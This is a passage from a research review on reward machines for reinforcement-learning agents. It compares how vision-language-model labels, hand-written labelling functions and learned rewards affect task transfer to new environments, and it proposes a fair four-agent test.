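Each run in the office used ten random maps. This should prevent most accidental orders, since the same place is unlikely to be on the way on every map. The researchers don't report results for maps the agent had never seen.

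### Vision-language models as detectors

A vision-language model answers written questions about images, so it might supply labels in a building where nobody has trained a detector. Parac and Ardon asked Gemma 4, an open-weight model, questions such as whether a drawer was open. On the coloured grid, its labels were 99.6% accurate. In a simulated scene with a robot arm, they were 99% accurate on whether a cube was inside a drawer, 75% on whether the drawer was open and 59% on whether a window was fully open. The window was open in 36% of the frames, so always answering "no" would have been 64% accurate.

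Parac and Ardon then trained agents with these labels. On three of the four tasks in the robot scene, the agents succeeded about as often as with perfect labels, partly because they also used facts such as "a locked drawer can't open." On the fourth task, closing and locking both the drawer and the window, they succeeded 53% of the time with the model's labels and 97% with perfect ones. A different training algorithm reached 92% with the model's labels, so the damage from bad labels also depends on how the agent learns.

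The grid and a third environment, a 3D room, used the same ten layouts for collecting data and for testing, so the results don't show how well the labels would work in an unfamiliar scene.

*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing this, because it uses vision-language models without training them on the test scenes. In one setup, a conventional planner proposes actions, and the model checks from images whether each action is possible and whether it worked. In the other, the model chooses the actions itself. The planner setup solved 46% of block-rearranging tasks, compared with 9% when the model chose the actions. In simulated households, the planner setup solved only 5%, compared with 34%. The robot couldn't see everything at once in the households, and errors in judging the images compounded.

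| Study | Source of the labels | Source of the machine or plan | Test in a changed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baert and colleagues | Groups of similar video frames | Demonstrations | None |
| Shehab and colleagues | Learned for each grid cell | Demonstrator's policy | None; second layout learned afresh |
| *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* | Noisy sensors for chosen events | Exploration | Ten maps per run, no new maps reported |
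| Parac and Ardon | Vision-language model | Experts | None |
| Merler and colleagues | Vision-language model | Hand-written planning rules | Many scenes, but nothing learned in a source |

None of these studies measured the accuracy of a learned specification or its labels in both a source setting and a changed one.

### Who supplies the labels in the new setting?

Most transfer experiments avoid the problem. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that nearly all deep-learning agents that follow formal specifications get their labels from functions that people wrote using the simulator's internal state. These functions stay correct in every new layout because the simulator's state always includes the location of objects such as the sink.

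Some of the best transfer results, including Chou and colleagues' coffee trip on a new map and Cho and colleagues' navigation tasks, had similar help. Machines that refer to "yellow checkpoints" likewise need something that recognises yellow. These tests show that a task's structure can carry over when someone provides correct labels in the target. We don't know how much would carry over without those labels. Parac and Ardon's comparison stayed in one setting, but it suggests that the loss can be near zero or exceed 40 percentage points, depending on the label.

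In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) remove the labelling function and write the reward machine's conditions directly in terms of what the agent observes. Their agents did as well as agents with ordinary reward machines. But if the agent observes its position, a condition such as "x is greater than 3" is specific to one floor plan, just like the reward table that lists wet tiles by their coordinates.

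Li and colleagues instead train a detector for each label on a small set of labelled recordings. The agent can then learn any task that people write as a reward machine with those labels, even one that requires behaviour that never occurs in the recordings. People don't have to label new recordings for each task, but they might have to for a new building.

### Would a reward with the same labels do as well?

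If correct labels account for most of the transfer, a scalar reward that uses them might transfer equally well. In the kitchen, one could give 1 for the first stop at the sink and 1 for the first stop at the shelf. This reward is correct in any layout. An algorithm that only had to learn the two numbers could not learn the accidental order, because such a reward can't express an order. For the same reason, the reward can't express that the coffee must come before the office.

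A more flexible reward could give a separate value to each combination of past and present stops. It could express both tasks, but like the machine, it would be left partly undetermined by the demonstrations, which never show a stop at the sink after a stop at the shelf. False labels would also accumulate, because a false *shelf* would stay in the record of past stops. These faults are therefore not specific to machines and formulas, since any description that can represent order may learn a wrong order, and any that has a memory can store a false label.

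The existing comparisons don't settle whether a learned reward would do as well. In the noisy office, agents with a recurrent neural network received the same labels but no machine, so they had to learn what to remember. They never solved the tasks reliably. This shows that a machine helps an agent learn a task from its reward, but the experiment didn't test a reward learned from demonstrations.

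Parac and Ardon gave their vision-language model the whole task description and turned its judgements of progress or success directly into a reward. When the task was to visit three triangles in order, agents with these rewards succeeded in 31% and 14% of episodes, compared with 100% for agents with the machine. But experts supplied the machine, and without it the model had to answer much harder questions, so the two groups of agents didn't have the same labels.

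Cho and colleagues did give all their methods the same measurements, but several of the methods that did worse had no memory.

A fair test in the kitchen would need four agents. Two would use a machine learned from the demonstrations, and two would use a reward with an equally large memory, learned from the same demonstrations. In each pair, one agent would get correct labels in the new kitchen, and the other would use detectors trained in the old one. Comparing the machine with the reward under correct labels would measure the benefit of structure, and comparing the agents within each pair would measure how much their performance depends on the labels.
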